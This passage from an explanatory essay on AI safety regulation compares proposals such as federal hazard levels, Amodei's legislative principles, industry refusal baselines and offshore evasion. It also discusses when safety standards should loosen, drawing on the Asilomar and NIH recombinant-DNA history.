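States could not fill that gap, because the bill would stop them from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked instead for a federal minimum that states may exceed. They also wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards.

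*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) comes closest to an absolute limit. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities and health officials assign laboratories to biosafety levels. A model's level would depend on how dangerous it is, so a careless rival could not lower it. Federal examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, but the proposal sets no date for revising them.

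Such a scale depends on knowledge that may not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected in June that another proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. The EPA's first twenty years of regulating toxic pollutants suggest what can happen when a law requires a safe level before anyone can measure one. Regulators could begin by requiring the safeguards that the best developers use, then replace them with risk-based levels as the methods improve.

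Amodei's five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limits, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would hardly matter if new generations came once a year. If AI research sped up until a generation took a few weeks, the wait would cap progress at about four to six generations a year, so the same fixed number would restrict developers more as the danger grew. But a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "much stronger" than the last.

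Senators have also discussed a rule closer to negligence law, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, September 2026). As in the tugboat case, what counts as reasonable would depend partly on what developers do, although officials could ask for more.

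The companies' own ideas rely more on current practice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes agreeing on consensus safeguards now and strengthening the rules as capabilities evolve, but it describes no mechanism to stop the standard from falling. The Frontier Model Forum's idea is to hold to the industry's current level, and what that would require depends on when developers measure it. If the ten firms record the year-one level and keep it, the baseline is 95%. If they measure again in year three, it could be the median of 90%, the average of 86% or even the worst firm's 60%. Sharing information about safeguards, as the Forum also suggests, would at least let the other firms notice the one at 60% before its level became normal.

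### When the strict rule does not bind everyone

A fixed standard does less good if dangerous users can go elsewhere. In year three the ten firms together receive 40,000 dangerous requests and answer 5,520. Suppose a law requires every firm to refuse at least 95% of such requests, and all comply except the worst, which operates abroad. If users give up when a chatbot refuses them, answered requests fall to 3,080, a cut of 44%. If everyone the other nine refuse tries the worst firm, with or without the law, the law cuts answered requests by only 8%, from about 18,400 to about 16,900.

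The true figure for deliberate misuse probably lies between the two, and the figure for accidents is close to the first. The usual remedy is to regulate what can be sold in a market, wherever the company is based. The American car rules applied to imported cars, so foreign manufacturers could not undercut domestic ones with dirtier engines. This works for chatbots that companies sell or host, but much less well for weights that anyone can download. For those, governments have to rely more on protecting the likely targets, for instance by controlling dangerous biological materials.

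### When a standard should loosen

A rule that could never loosen would be a mistake, because sometimes a danger turns out to be small. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to limit experiments that moved genes between species, because they feared creating new diseases. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned those limits into strict guidelines for the research it funded. Scientists then tested the danger in a maximum-containment laboratory by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The agency began relaxing the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s most such experiments were exempt.

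The agency loosened its rules because of evidence about the danger, in published decisions that critics could challenge. Under a moving anchor, the ten firms' standard falls to 90% because the firms became less careful, which doesn't show that the requests became less dangerous. A good design can therefore allow loosening without drift if officials have to show what they learned about the risk.

Regulators should require more evidence before relaxing a rule if they cannot reverse the decision. If a regulator relaxes the filters on a hosted chatbot and misuse rises, it can order them restored within days, but it cannot undo a decision to let a developer publish a model's weights. In November 2026 the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in the UK's rules in *Guardrails for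 growth* (2026). The first gap on its list was that the country had yet to define which harms and risks are acceptable. Without that definition, officials cannot tell whether a danger has proved small enough to relax a rule.
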